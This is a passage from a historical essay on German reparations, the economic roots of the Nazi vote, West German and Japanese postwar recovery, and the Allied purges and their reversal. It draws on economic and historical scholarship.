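Germany's borrowing was partly a response to the rules of the Dawes Plan. Germany paid reparations in marks into its own central bank, and a committee under an American official decided when it was safe to change them into foreign currency. If foreign currency ran short, private lenders were paid first. Ritschl argues in *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933* that this priority gave Germany a reason to borrow as much as it could, because every new private loan made it harder for the Allies to collect reparations. It also let American banks lend without worrying much about reparations.

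The Young Plan, which replaced the Dawes Plan in 1929, lowered the payments but removed most of the protection that had let private lenders be paid before reparations. Germany was to pay for fifty-nine years, with less than 2 billion marks due in each of the first ten. It had to pay 660 million a year whatever happened, but could postpone the rest in a crisis. Private lenders could no longer count on being paid first, and Ritschl thinks this is why foreign credit suddenly dried up.

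Marks notes that American lending to Germany had already slowed in 1928, before the Young Plan, when the New York stock market offered better returns, and that money began to leave Germany on a large scale only after the Nazis' success in the September 1930 election. The Young Plan probably made the shortage of credit worse, but it can't have started it.

Even a reduction in reparations gave nationalists another chance to campaign. The University of Oregon's *The Burden of Reparations* points out that every rescheduling reopened the question of war guilt. Hitler and the conservative nationalists forced a referendum on the Young Plan in December 1929. Only 5.8 million people, about 14 percent of the electorate, voted against the plan, but the campaign gave Hitler national attention and wealthy backers.

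Germany had a good reason to pay reparations while the loans lasted. A government that defaulted in 1927 would have saved about 1.5 billion marks a year but lost access to considerably more in new credit. Once lenders began withdrawing their money, Germany had much less to lose by defaulting. It had complied out of self-interest, and that depended on investors who had made no promise to keep lending. By the end of 1930, about two-thirds of Germany's net foreign debt was in short-term loans.

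### Could Germany have paid?

In 1919 Keynes put the most that Germany could safely pay at £2 billion, or about 40 billion gold marks. The French economist Étienne Mantoux attacked this estimate in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946). He observed that Hitler had spent several times as much on weapons each year as Keynes had said Germany could afford in reparations. Marks and Schuker also think that Germany lacked the will to pay rather than the means. In 1924 the British expert Josiah Stamp estimated that the German government would have a surplus of 4.5 billion marks a year if Germans paid taxes at the same rates as the victors' citizens, but the Dawes committee did not insist on this.

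Mantoux's comparison leaves out the problem of obtaining foreign currency. The German government could pay its own arms factories in marks, but the Allies wanted dollars, pounds and francs. To earn them without borrowing, Germany had to sell more abroad than it bought. Keynes argued in 1929 that it could do so only by cutting wages and prices severely, and that even then foreign customers might not increase their purchases enough. The Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin replied that the payments would make the receiving countries richer and the Germans poorer. The receiving countries would then buy more German goods and the Germans would buy fewer imports, so German prices would not have to fall as far.

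In 1931 Germany exported nearly 3 billion marks more than it imported, enough to cover a full year of reparations even under the Dawes Plan. The surplus arose largely because Germans had become too poor to buy foreign goods. Marks notes that in 1930 and 1931 Germany earned enough foreign currency to pay reparations in full, but not to pay interest on its private debts as well.

Germany could therefore have paid a good deal more than it did, as Mantoux and Marks say, though Keynes was right that paying would have hurt. But capacity matters less than it seems, because Germans, Marks writes, regarded reparations from first to last as "a gratuitous insult". A democratic government would have had to raise taxes to pay a debt that nearly all its voters rejected, so perhaps no chancellor could have collected enough to pay even a bill well within Germany's means.

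### The slump and the Nazi vote

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the Depression by cutting spending and raising taxes through emergency decrees. He hoped, among other things, that visible suffering would persuade the Allies to give up reparations. In a sense it did. President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year suspension of payments in June 1931, and Germany paid almost nothing after that. A conference at Lausanne in effect ended reparations in July 1932, and the Nazis won 37 percent of the vote later that month.

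In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues tested whether Brüning's spending cuts helped the Nazis. They compared changes in spending and votes within 98 cities over the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933, allowing for unemployment and local output. Spending one standard deviation higher went with a Nazi vote share 0.42 standard deviations lower, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.68. Cuts to health and welfare mattered most, and the Nazis also gained more where death rates rose.

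A city might have cut more because it was already in deeper trouble, so Galofré-Vilà and colleagues looked for cuts that were unrelated to local conditions. National cuts had a larger effect on cities that had relied more on money from Berlin before the crisis. When they used this reliance to predict each city's cuts, the estimated effect was somewhat larger, at 0.68, but its confidence interval only just excluded zero. They also used tax records from 1,024 districts and compared neighbouring districts on either side of state borders. Where the state's budget was one standard deviation tighter, the Nazi vote share was about 0.28 standard deviations higher.

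The second study concerns the banking crisis of July 1931, when Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed after a textile company went bankrupt owing it the equivalent of 80 percent of the bank's capital. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues used the bank's branches and its ties to 5,610 companies to identify the towns that depended on it. Incomes in those towns fell by 7.8 percentage points more than in others, where the average fall was 14 points. Dependence on Danatbank had not predicted the Nazi vote in any earlier election, but it raised that vote by as much as 2.9 points between September 1930 and July 1932, about 15 percent of the party's average gain.

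In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, Danatbank's presence added 6 points to the Nazi vote. Dresdner Bank failed in the same week and did similar economic damage, but brought no comparable rise in Nazi votes. Doerr and colleagues suggest the difference lay in whom people blamed. The press and the Nazis had singled out Danatbank's Jewish director, Jakob Goldschmidt, for blame. Hardship, like the defeat of 1918, seems to have helped the Nazis most where people already had someone to hate for it.

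Both studies are carefully done, and their findings support each other. But they compare one place with another, so they cannot measure the effect of anything that moved voters by the same amount everywhere, such as anger at the treaty. They also use the election of September 1930 as their baseline, so they do not explain the Nazis' first large gain, which came in that election, before the banking crisis and only weeks after Brüning's first decree. Marks stresses that foreign policy, including demands to repeal the Young Plan, dominated that campaign, but the treaty had been just as unpopular in 1928.

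Historians also dispute whether Brüning had any alternative to cuts. In 1979 Knut Borchardt argued that he had none, because Germany had borrowed so heavily in good years that nobody would lend to it in bad ones. Ho, Lin and Yeh note in *Borchardt Hypothesis* that the argument is so sensitive in Germany because it bears on who shared responsibility for the Nazis' rise. If Borchardt is right, the recovery of the 1920s helped cause its own collapse, and a chancellor more reluctant to make cuts could have done little about it.

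### Dismantling and the American change of policy

At Potsdam in August 1945 the Allies agreed to take reparations mainly as factories and equipment, because they wanted to avoid another cycle of cash payments and loans. A plan of March 1946 would have held German industry to about half its 1938 level and steel production to 5.8 million tons a year, roughly a quarter of prewar output. These terms were harsher than any in the London Schedule.

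In Directive JCS 1067, issued in the spring of 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Germany to take no steps toward the country's economic rehabilitation, except to prevent disease and unrest that might endanger his troops. General Lucius Clay, who ran the American military government, thought the directive unworkable and made full use of the exception. Rations in the western zones fell at times to little more than 1,000 calories a day, and American and British taxpayers were paying for much of the food. In May 1946 Clay stopped sending dismantled factory equipment from his zone to the other powers as reparations.

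In July 1947 the Joint Chiefs replaced the order with JCS 1779, which stated that a prosperous Europe needed "the economic contributions of a stable and productive Germany". The next month the Americans and British nearly doubled the steel limit, to 10.7 million tons. The change came a little over two years after the surrender, while the occupiers still governed the country. The Allies had also eased their economic terms in the 1920s, but usually after Germany had defaulted or resisted, and German politicians learned that refusing to pay worked.

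Dismantling nevertheless continued, and Germans hated it. Workers blocked the gates of several plants in 1949 and 1950. In November 1949 Adenauer persuaded the western powers to take many factories off the dismantling list in return for West Germany joining the international authority that supervised the Ruhr. Kurt Schumacher, the leader of the Social Democrats, called him the chancellor of the Allies. Similar charges had ruined politicians in the 1920s and led to the death of one of them. But Adenauer could point to factories that were still running, and he increased his vote by half at the next election.

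The removals did less economic damage than people feared. They took perhaps 5 percent of western Germany's industrial capacity, and wartime investment had left the country with more industrial plant in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing. The Soviet Union took far more from its own zone, first in machinery and then in current production until 1953. That June, East German workers rose against higher work quotas, and Soviet tanks put them down.

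### The currency reform and the Marshall Plan

On 20 June 1948 the western Allies introduced the Deutsche Mark. Each person could exchange 40 old marks for 40 new ones at once, and 20 more later. Wages and rents converted at one to one, but savers received only 6.50 new marks for every 100 old ones. Ludwig Erhard, the German official in charge of the economy in the American and British zones, lifted price controls on many goods at the same time. Shops filled almost immediately with stock that traders had been hoarding. By official figures, industrial production rose from about half its 1936 level in June to nearly four-fifths by December.

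Many Germans resented the currency reform of 1948. Prices jumped, some nine million workers joined a one-day strike against Erhard's policies in November 1948, and unemployment passed a million early in 1949. Savers lost almost everything for the second time in a generation, but this time an occupation government had taken the money, before there was a West German state for voters to blame. A 1952 law taxed people who still had property and used the money to compensate some of those who had lost theirs, including refugees from the east.

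Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. West Germany received around $1.4 billion, less than half of Britain's share. This aid equalled roughly 2 percent of West German national income in each year of the programme. West Germany had also received about $1.6 billion in earlier American relief, mostly food.

*The Marshall Plan* (1991), by J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen, agrees with sceptics that such sums were too small to have rebuilt Europe directly, but argues that the plan worked by changing policy. American officials used the aid to press governments to balance budgets, stabilize currencies and free prices and trade. Governments sold the American goods for local money and needed American approval to spend the proceeds. DeLong and Eichengreen suggest that without this pressure, western Europe might have kept its wartime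 controls and stagnated as Argentina did.

Other historians think recovery was already under way. Alan Milward argued in 1984 that western Europe ran short of dollars in 1947 because it was investing so fast. For western Germany, Werner Abelshauser dates the turning point to the autumn of 1947, after the railways were working again but before the new currency and Marshall aid. He suspects that the official figures exaggerate the 1948 jump in output, because firms had previously hidden part of their production. In 1985 Albrecht Ritschl reworked the evidence on electricity use and reached estimates closer to the official figures.

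The argument that Marshall aid worked by changing recipients' policies does not fit West Germany very well. The Americans governed there and did not need to use aid to bargain for a currency reform, and very little of the aid had arrived by the end of 1948. The Marshall Plan may have mattered more for how it treated Germany's creditors. Helge Berger and Ritschl argued in 1995 that Washington used the plan to make the other recipients set aside their claims on Germany and reopen trade with it. France had little choice but to accept a German recovery if it wanted American help with its own.

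Late in 1950 West Germany ran out of foreign currency, as Germany had in 1931. France attached political conditions to any help in 1931, including that Germany drop a planned customs union with Austria. In 1950 the other members of the European Payments Union, a clearing system that American aid had helped to set up, lent West Germany an extra $120 million, which it repaid within months. Fifteen years earlier those governments would have had good reason to fear that a recovery might fund German aggression, but by 1950 American troops were there to guard against it.

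### The debts of the first war and the second

The London Debt Agreement of 27 February 1953 covered Germany's prewar debts and its debts for postwar American, British and French aid. Creditors reduced the total of about 30 billion marks by roughly half. West Germany was to pay 567 million marks a year for the first five years and 765 million a year after that. The initial annual payment equalled about 3 percent of West Germany's exports in 1953 and half a percent of its national income, well under a quarter of the burden under the Dawes Plan. The payments did not rise with exports, so West Germans kept the gains from their recovery.

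The agreement also put off reparations claims from the war until a final peace settlement. This leniency hurt countries such as Poland and Greece, which had suffered enormously, received little, and still raised the matter decades later. The agreement also deferred some interest on the bonds of the 1920s, which had helped finance the Versailles reparations, until German unification. According to The Moscow Times (2010), Germany was due to pay the last of this interest on 3 October 2010. The united Germany finished paying even though nobody could plausibly have forced it to.

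West Germany also took on a large debt to creditors who had much less power to demand payment than its other creditors. In September 1952 Adenauer agreed to give Israel 3 billion marks in goods and services, and a further 450 million marks to Jewish organizations. He did so partly to restore Germany's standing with the United States. In a poll that August, only 11 percent of West Germans supported the payments without reservation. Many members of his coalition abstained when parliament voted, and the treaty passed with the support of the Social Democrats.

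### Japan

Japan recovered later than West Germany and with less help. In 1948 the United States decided that it wanted a stable ally more than a weak one, and in May 1949 it stopped removing Japanese factories as reparations. Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker who had helped draft the plans for the German currency reform, arrived in Japan in February 1949. He made the Japanese government run a budget surplus, ended cheap loans to industry and fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar. Inflation stopped, but many companies failed, and the national railways alone dismissed nearly 100,000 workers.

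The Korean War, which began in June 1950, revived Japan's economy. By the end of 1953, American forces had spent about $2.3 billion in Japan on trucks, cloth, repairs and other goods and services, more than the roughly $2 billion in aid Japan received during the occupation. Japan had also paid for much of the occupation itself, at first with about a third of its government's regular budget. Dollar estimates are rough because the yen had no single exchange rate before 1949, but over the whole occupation Japan paid more in occupation costs than it received in aid.

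Japan's recovery owed more to trade and the American military presence than to generosity, which explains little on its own. The United States opened its market to Japanese goods and backed Japan's entry into the world trading system in 1955, over British objections. Reparations also helped Japanese companies gain customers in countries that Japan had recently occupied. Under agreements with Burma, the Philippines, Indonesia and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1959, Japan promised about $1 billion, mostly in its own products and services.

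### Prosperity and acceptance

West Germans did not approve of their new state at first, but their opinion improved as they grew richer. In 1951 the Allensbach polling institute asked people when in the twentieth century Germany had done best. About 40 percent named the peacetime years under Hitler, and 2 percent named the present. The share choosing the present rose to 42 percent by 1959 and to more than 60 percent by 1963. These figures are better evidence that people were satisfied with their lives than that they thought the settlement just. They do show that *s*, the value Germans put on life under the settlement, rose a great deal in a decade.

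The refugees and expellees from the east had lost the most and had the strongest reason to want the border changed. Yet a party that represented them won only 5.9 percent of the national vote in 1953 and 4.6 percent in 1957, too little to keep its seats. Unemployment fell from 11 percent in 1950 to about 1 percent in 1960. Expellee organizations went on claiming the lost lands, and both large parties humoured them for years, but people who had new homes in West Germany were unlikely to risk a war to recover their old ones. Because of the recovery, the demand had lost its urgency well before the government gave up the claim in 1970.

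Germany's recovery in 1924–29 built less support for the Versailles settlement than its recovery after 1948 did for the later one. In the 1920s foreign banks supplied the money and could withdraw it at will. In German politics the settlement mainly meant reparations, and both the London Schedule and the Dawes Plan raised the payments as Germany recovered. Voters who credited the recovery to their own government or to New York lenders could consistently want to be rid of Versailles. After 1948 prosperity came with the new currency, access to western markets and an American guarantee, and a government that broke with the settlement would have put all of them at risk. The second recovery also lasted four times as long as the first before a recession.

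West Germany's recession of 1966–67 was very mild, but the far-right National Democratic Party entered several state parliaments and won almost 10 percent in Baden-Württemberg in 1968. After growth returned, it took 4.3 percent in the 1969 national election and won no seats. The slump of the early 1980s was more serious, with more than two million West Germans out of work, the highest number in over thirty years. Yet the National Democrats received only 0.2 percent in the election of March 1983. By then West Germans could go through a bad slump without turning against the settlement, although unemployment was less than a third of its level in 1932, and the unemployed had benefits of the kind Brüning's government had cut. Japanese voters did not turn to a party that wanted to overturn the terms of 1945 either, though their economy stagnated for most of the 1990s.

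## Purges and the replacement of elites

Economic recovery gave ordinary West Germans and Japanese something to lose, but generals, judges and senior officials can do more than voters to undermine a settlement. According to the argument from elites, a settlement holds if the people with most to gain from revision lose power to people who gain from compliance. This can work without anyone changing their mind, because the government then acts on different people's *s* and *V*.

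Marcum argues that an occupier can tell strongly hostile local leaders from merely reluctant ones by leaving them no choice except to comply or refuse. A purge then removes the hostile ones. But everyone who loses a career in a purge has a new reason to want the settlement gone, so the occupier must either keep these people out for good or later give them something to lose. In West Germany and Japan, most of them had regained their rights, and often their jobs, by the mid-1950s, which complicates the argument.

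### The old elites of the Weimar Republic

The Weimar Republic (1919 to 1933) kept most of the people who had run the state under the Kaiser. On 10 November 1918 General Wilhelm Groener, Ludendorff's successor, offered Friedrich Ebert, the head of the new government, the army's support if he left the officers in command and opposed a Bolshevik revolution. Ebert accepted. The Treaty of Versailles later cut the officer corps to 4,000 but let the army choose who stayed, and its commander, Hans von Seeckt, favoured men from the old General Staff. Thousands of other officers lost their careers, and many joined paramilitary groups.

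The government had ordered a naval brigade to disband to meet Allied troop limits. In March 1920 the brigade occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. Seeckt would not send troops against it. A general strike defeated the putsch within days, with help from senior officials who refused to take Kapp's orders. Only one of the putsch's leaders went to prison.

The judges also kept their posts. In 1922 the statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right since the revolution and 22 by the left. The courts had left 326 of the right-wing murders unpunished, but only four of the left-wing ones. In 1924 a Munich court convicted Hitler of high treason, and he was free by Christmas. The Allies also had little success with German judges. In February 1920 they demanded the surrender of about 900 suspected war criminals. Germany refused,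 and the Allies let its supreme court in Leipzig try a sample instead. In 1921 the court tried a dozen men and convicted six, none of whom received more than four years.

Article 129 of the Weimar constitution guaranteed civil servants the rights they had acquired under the monarchy. The historian Andreas Wirsching, in *After Nazism* (ed. Zarusky, Schrafstetter and Schlemmer, 2021), quotes a Württemberg official who said in 1948 that he had trained under the monarchy, held office in the republic and joined the Third Reich "simply as a professional civil servant". Industrialists recognised the trade unions in 1918 and kept their companies. Alfred Hugenberg, a former head of Krupp's management, bought newspapers and a film company, took over the German National People's Party in 1928 and led the campaign against the Young Plan alongside Hitler.

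Prussia, which had three-fifths of Germany's population, was an exception. After the Kapp putsch, its Social Democratic ministers replaced many provincial governors and police chiefs with supporters of the republic. But in July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used President Hindenburg's emergency powers to depose the Prussian government, and the army enforced the order in Berlin. Six months later Papen persuaded Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. Loyal officials in one state could do little while men of the old army controlled the presidency and the troops.

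The old elites therefore did much to destroy the republic, but it is less clear that they caused the German desire to revise the treaty. Social Democrats rejected the eastern border too, and one of them led the cabinet that approved secret rearmament in 1928. A thorough purge in 1919 might have kept Hitler out of office and still left a government that wanted Danzig back.

### Questionnaires and tribunals

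In 1945 the Allies began by arresting people according to rank. Anyone who had held a listed post in the Nazi party, the SS or the police could expect to be interned, and the four powers interned more than 400,000 Germans over the next five years. In the American zone, people who held or wanted a responsible job had to answer 131 questions about their careers, incomes and memberships. According to German History in Documents and Images, the military government had almost 1.4 million completed questionnaires by March 1946. It had dismissed about 42 percent of public officials by the end of the winter. The town of Wasserburg am Inn lost twenty doctors, who were probably all the doctors it had.

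The Americans could not read so many forms, and they needed Germans to run the country. On 5 March 1946 they handed denazification to German authorities under a Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism. About 13.4 million adults in the American zone had to register, of whom about 3.67 million had belonged to the Nazi party or its organizations. The German states set up 545 tribunals, staffed mostly by laymen, to sort them into five groups. Major offenders and offenders faced up to ten years in a labour camp, lesser offenders went on probation, followers usually paid a fine, and exonerated people paid nothing.

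The law presumed that anyone who had held certain posts was guilty, so the accused had to prove otherwise. They collected testimonials from priests, neighbours and, where possible, a Jewish acquaintance. Germans called these *Persilscheine*, after a washing powder. To clear the backlog, the tribunals took simple cases first and left the serious ones until 1947 and 1948, when the Americans wanted to finish quickly. *Clays Entnazifizierungsberater 1946/47* recounts that, while officials were still drafting the law, Walter Dorn, an American historian who advised General Clay, warned against including mere followers.

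German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)* reports that by August 1949 the denazification law had applied to 3,623,112 people in the American zone. Amnesties, chiefly for the young and the poor, covered 2,504,686 of them. Tribunals judged 950,126 and placed 2.5 percent of these, about 24,000 people, in the two most serious categories of offender. The French placed only 0.1 percent in those categories, and the British published no figures for them. The zones counted so differently that the percentages are a poor guide to which was strictest, although other evidence also suggests it was the American zone.

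The historian Lutz Niethammer called the tribunals "factories" for producing followers. *After Nazism* argues that this is too dismissive, because the tribunals imposed substantial fines, made Nazi crimes public and kept former Nazis out of public life in the first years after the war. This exclusion mattered most for the settlement, because while hundreds of thousands of compromised people could not hold office, others founded the parties and wrote the Basic Law. Adenauer, whom the Nazis had removed as mayor of Cologne in 1933, and Schumacher, who had spent most of their rule in concentration camps, already led the two largest parties when the old officials returned.

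Allied courts tried a much smaller number of prominent people. Taylor (1949), the chief prosecutor at the later American trials, reports in *Statistical Table of the Nuremberg Trials* that the judges convicted ten of the fourteen jurists tried and 27 of the 41 industrialists from Flick, IG Farben and Krupp. John McCloy, the American high commissioner, had released the last of the convicted industrialists by February 1951, and he gave Alfried Krupp his company back.

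### Who the party members were

The Nazi Party's own records help explain why a purge based on membership went wrong. In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitized nearly all the surviving membership cards, which cover more than 10 million members (Harvard Gazette, *Who joined the Nazi Party*, 2026), and linked them to census data. As the party grew, its members became more like other Germans in occupation, age and religion, but SS members stayed different. Bosshart and colleagues found them younger, better educated and more fanatical, measuring fanaticism by whether people wore Nazi insignia in their card photographs.

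If later Nazi Party members were much like their neighbours, purging all of them meant purging a cross-section of the country, which no government could do for long and still staff its hospitals and railways. The records are more useful for identifying the committed minority, who tended to have joined before 1933 or to have served in the SS, but they do not show what any member did. Hans Globke, who ran Adenauer's chancellery, had co-written a legal commentary on the Nuremberg race laws but had never joined the party. German historians now separate "formal" guilt (membership) from "material" guilt (conduct), a distinction that the American Historical Association traces partly to the categories of denazification.

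### Amnesties and the return of the officials

West Germany's first parliament started undoing the purge within months of its election. Frei, in *Adenauer's Germany and the Nazi Past*, describes a "policy for the past" that granted amnesty to most former Nazis and excluded the few who remained openly committed. An amnesty law of December 1949 covered sentences of up to six months, and up to a year on probation. By January 1951 it had benefited 792,176 people, according to *Amnesty and Amnesia*, The New Republic's review of Frei's book. Most were black marketeers and other petty offenders, which makes it hard to tell how many Nazi criminals benefited from this amnesty and a second one in 1954, as Blackbourn notes in *More Reconciliation than Truth*. Frei puts the number in the tens of thousands, including some who had killed people.

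A 1951 law, passed under Article 131 of the Basic Law, restored the pensions and job rights of more than 400,000 officials and career soldiers. It excluded members of the Gestapo unless the state had transferred them there from another service, but many qualified under that exception. In 1954 German prosecutors charged only 183 people with Nazi crimes.

By 1953, people covered by Article 131 held about 30 percent of federal government jobs and 75 percent of those in the ministry for expellees. Those covered included officials who had fled from the lost eastern lands, and one would expect to find many of them in the expellee ministry. The New Republic therefore goes too far in treating everyone covered by the article as a returning Nazi official.

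Wirsching reports from personnel files that former Nazi Party members held 67 percent of the senior posts in the West German interior ministry in 1961, the highest share in any year, and former members of the SA, the party's paramilitary force, held 47 percent. But only about 4 percent of the ministry's leading officials from 1949 to 1969 had joined the party before 1933, and about 2 percent had belonged to the SS. The ministry had mostly taken back administrative lawyers who had made their careers under Hitler, and far fewer of the party's early activists.

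Some of the lawyers had nevertheless done terrible things. Gerhard Scheffler had been mayor of Posen, in occupied Poland, and was involved in the extermination policy in that region. He lived under a false name after the war, obtained a certificate of exoneration in 1949, joined the interior ministry in 1950 and became head of its social affairs department in 1956.

### Japan's purge and its reversal

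On 4 January 1946 MacArthur ordered the Japanese government to exclude seven categories of people from public office, including war criminals, career officers and extreme nationalists. The order, reproduced in the National Diet Library's *Removal and Exclusion of Undesirable Personnel from Public Office*, cites the Potsdam Declaration's demand to remove those who had "deceived and misled the people of Japan". Japanese committees screened people under American supervision and had barred about 210,000 by 1948. Starecka's *Przebieg i skutki czystki politycznej w okupowanej Japonii* lists teachers, journalists and business leaders among the targets, but about four-fifths of those purged were military men and fewer than 2,000 were civil servants.

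The purge hit parliament much harder than the ministries. Roughly four in five members elected to the lower house in April 1946 were new to it. Hatoyama Ichirō's Liberal Party won the most seats, but the occupation authorities purged him on 4 May, hours before he was to become prime minister. *Occupation Authorities, the Hatoyama Purge* argues that American planners had been assessing individual Japanese conservatives since the war, and that their work influenced the decision to remove Hatoyama and accept Yoshida Shigeru. Yoshida, a former diplomat, had spent weeks in a military prison in 1945 for supporting an early peace. As a conservative with little sympathy for the army, he was close to the ideal replacement in the argument from elites.

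In 1950 the Americans turned the purge against communists. On 6 June MacArthur told Yoshida to remove the 24 members of the Communist Party's central committee from public life, under the same directives he had used against militarists, as the National Diet Library records. Employers then dismissed more than ten thousand suspected communists. Meanwhile, people purged earlier were returning to public life. Bisson notes in *The Economic Purge in Japan* that all but a handful of the purged business leaders were free of restrictions during 1951. When the occupation ended in April 1952, fewer than 9,000 people remained under the ban, and the Japanese government soon lifted it for them too.

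For more than five years from December 1954, every prime minister of Japan was a man whom the occupation had barred from office. The first was Hatoyama, whose foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, had signed the surrender and then served several years in prison for war crimes. Ishibashi Tanzan, whom the Americans had purged in 1947, followed Hatoyama in 1956. His successor, Kishi, had signed the declaration of war in 1941 and spent three years in prison as a war crimes suspect.

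The Americans kept Emperor Hirohito, the most important member of the old elite, from the start. In January 1946 MacArthur told Washington that he had found no firm evidence against Hirohito and that putting him on trial might require a million more troops. The number was surely an exaggeration meant to end the discussion. Keeping the emperor helped MacArthur a good deal, because it let Japanese officials obey the occupation without feeling disloyal and gave him something to bargain with. When his staff presented their draft constitution that February, they told Japanese ministers that accepting it would make the emperor practically safe from other Allied governments that wanted to try him. Hirohito lost all political power under the new constitution and reigned until 1989. The historian John Dower argued in *Embracing Defeat* (1999) that protecting him made it much harder for the Japanese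 to discuss responsibility for the war. Ordinary people had little reason to examine their own part in it if the man in whose name they had fought was not to blame.

### Land and the conglomerates

Land reform changed Japanese society far more than the purge did, and no later government reversed it. Tenants worked almost half of Japan's farmland in 1945, and many paid half their crop in rent. Under a law of October 1946, the government bought all the land of absentee landlords and, in most of the country, everything above one hectare that a resident landlord rented out. It sold the land to the people who farmed it. About 1.9 million hectares had changed hands by 1950, and the share under tenancy fell to around a tenth. The government paid landlords at fixed prices, and inflation was so high that the payment for a field was sometimes only enough to buy a few packets of cigarettes.

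Japan's land reform lasted partly because Japanese officials had prepared a weaker version of their own before the Americans stepped in. Several million families owned land because of a law passed under the occupation, and they became some of the country's most dependable conservative voters. The reform may also have weakened militarism, since right-wing officers in the 1930s had often invoked rural misery and many of their soldiers came from poor villages. This is hard to prove, because farmers' incomes also rose after the war for other reasons.

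The attack on the *zaibatsu*, the family-owned conglomerates, achieved less. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of all company capital at the end of the war. The occupation dissolved their holding companies, sold the families' shares and taxed away most of their wealth. In February 1948 it listed 325 companies for possible break-up, but after American policy changed it split only eleven. The banks survived intact, and during the 1950s many of the old member companies regrouped around them, though under professional managers. In any case, the conglomerates' owners had less reason than the generals to want the settlement revised, because although they had profited from the empire, they could do at least as well selling to Americans.

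### Why the returning elites did so little damage

The simplest defence of the purges, that only the top level mattered, works fairly well for West Germany but fails for Japan. Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler were dead, and the judges at Nuremberg had sentenced most of their surviving colleagues to death or long imprisonment. The annexations in the east and land reform in the Soviet zone had destroyed the estates of the Prussian landowners, who had supplied many of the Kaiser's officers and influenced Hindenburg. In Japan, however, Nobusuke Kishi, who had been in the cabinet when the country attacked Pearl Harbor, became prime minister in 1957.

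The Allies abolished the German and Japanese armed forces, so officers who later returned to service did so individually and on terms set by others. In 1955 West Germany set up a civilian board to examine every applicant for the rank of colonel or above, and the board rejected several dozen. After the First World War, Hans von Seeckt had chosen the German army's officers himself. The constitution of 1919 had also protected civil servants' existing rights, but in December 1953 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that all civil service appointments had ended with the surrender on 8 May 1945. Officials who had returned since then therefore owed their posts and pensions to the new state.

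That gave them good reason to behave. Schlemmer and Schrafstetter's introduction to *After Nazism* describes pressure to respect parliamentary democracy that grew steadily in the later 1950s and produced a "cowering opportunism" among the former elites. Scheffler fits this description. He wrote in his private notes that he could not take much pleasure in the democracy in Bonn and tried never to attract attention. He complied with the settlement without accepting it, but a senior official who keeps quiet until he retires does not overturn a settlement.

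Former Nazis did influence policy where nobody stopped them. For example, the interior ministry's social affairs department wanted its 1961 welfare law to allow the forced detention of adults it considered "at social risk", an idea with a long and ugly history in Germany. Parliament agreed, but the Constitutional Court struck down the provision in 1967. The Insider, a Russian news site, argues that new legal and political institutions did more than the purge to prevent a relapse. This case supports that argument, and so does Japan, where Hatoyama wanted to amend Article 9 but could not get the votes. His 1956 bill to change the electoral system, which might have given his party two-thirds of the seats, also failed.

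East Germany had a deeper purge. The Soviet authorities and German communists removed most former Nazis from the courts, schools and senior administration, and they trained workers as judges in courses that at first lasted only months. The Local reports that former Nazi Party members made up 14 percent of the staff in the East German interior ministry, about a fifth of the West German peak. The figure surprised researchers because the regime had claimed to employ almost none. The new rulers also used ordinary ex-Nazis and founded a National Democratic Party to attract them.

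The new East German elite owed its position to the settlement and defended it to the end, but most of the population never accepted it. Replacing a country's rulers can therefore keep its government compliant for decades, but it does not make the public accept the settlement. Comparing the two Germanys can't show that a deeper purge would have harmed the West, because the East was also poorer and a dictatorship. In Austria, by contrast, an amnesty in 1948 ended denazification for about 90 percent of former Nazis, and democracy also survived there.

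### Silence and its price

In January 1983, at a conference in Berlin marking fifty years since Hitler came to power, the philosopher Hermann Lübbe argued that West Germans had been right to say little about one another's pasts. He said that most of the population had supported the Nazis until 1945, and any new state had to be built with those people. Schildt, who was in the audience, quotes his central claim in *Zur Durchsetzung einer Apologie* (2013), that "a certain quiet" was the necessary medium for turning the postwar population into citizens of the Federal Republic. In Lübbe's view, neighbours and colleagues had not repressed or forgotten the crimes. They knew what a man had done and were discreet about it, so long as he supported the new order.

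Other speakers objected that the silence had favoured one side. The writer Carola Stern said that the Cold War had quickly made the left the new enemy, so that returning exiles such as Willy Brandt had to justify themselves while former Nazis did not. The historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler said that West Germany's pragmatism had done harm, for which the student protesters of 1968 held the country to account. Schildt adds that Lübbe's picture of the 1950s does not match the archives, which historians had hardly used in 1983. Resisters and exiles had not taken over the universities, as Lübbe implied they had, and a career in Himmler's security headquarters could improve a man's chances of becoming a city's chief of police.

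Frei shows how much harm the leniency did. Killers went free, judges who had served Hitler returned to the bench, and parliamentarians used the word "victim" for officials who had lost their jobs in the purge. He also finds that integration alone did not keep Nazis out of politics. In January 1953 the British arrested Werner Naumann, once a senior aide to Goebbels, and five associates who were infiltrating the Free Democrats, a party in Adenauer's coalition. The German government had failed to see how serious the plot was. Yet Frei concludes, much like Lübbe, that only this lenient period made the later, open confrontation with the past possible. The New Republic objects that his evidence does not show this. It argues that democracy did not necessarily need amnesty just because the two arrived together, and that early trials, held while witnesses' memories were fresh, might have made democracy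 more secure.

The objection is strongest for people who had committed serious crimes. Lübbe argues that a democracy could not treat millions of voters as enemies, but the killers were a small minority of those millions. Adenauer did have political reasons to protect some of them. He needed the small nationalist parties in his coalition, and veterans' groups hinted that the new army would lack loyal soldiers unless the convicted officers went free. He never tested how far the parties and veterans' groups would have gone. Many West Germans disliked the large cases that prosecutors did bring, above all the trial of Auschwitz personnel in Frankfurt from 1963 to 1965. These cases did not endanger the state, though by then it was also much richer and more secure.

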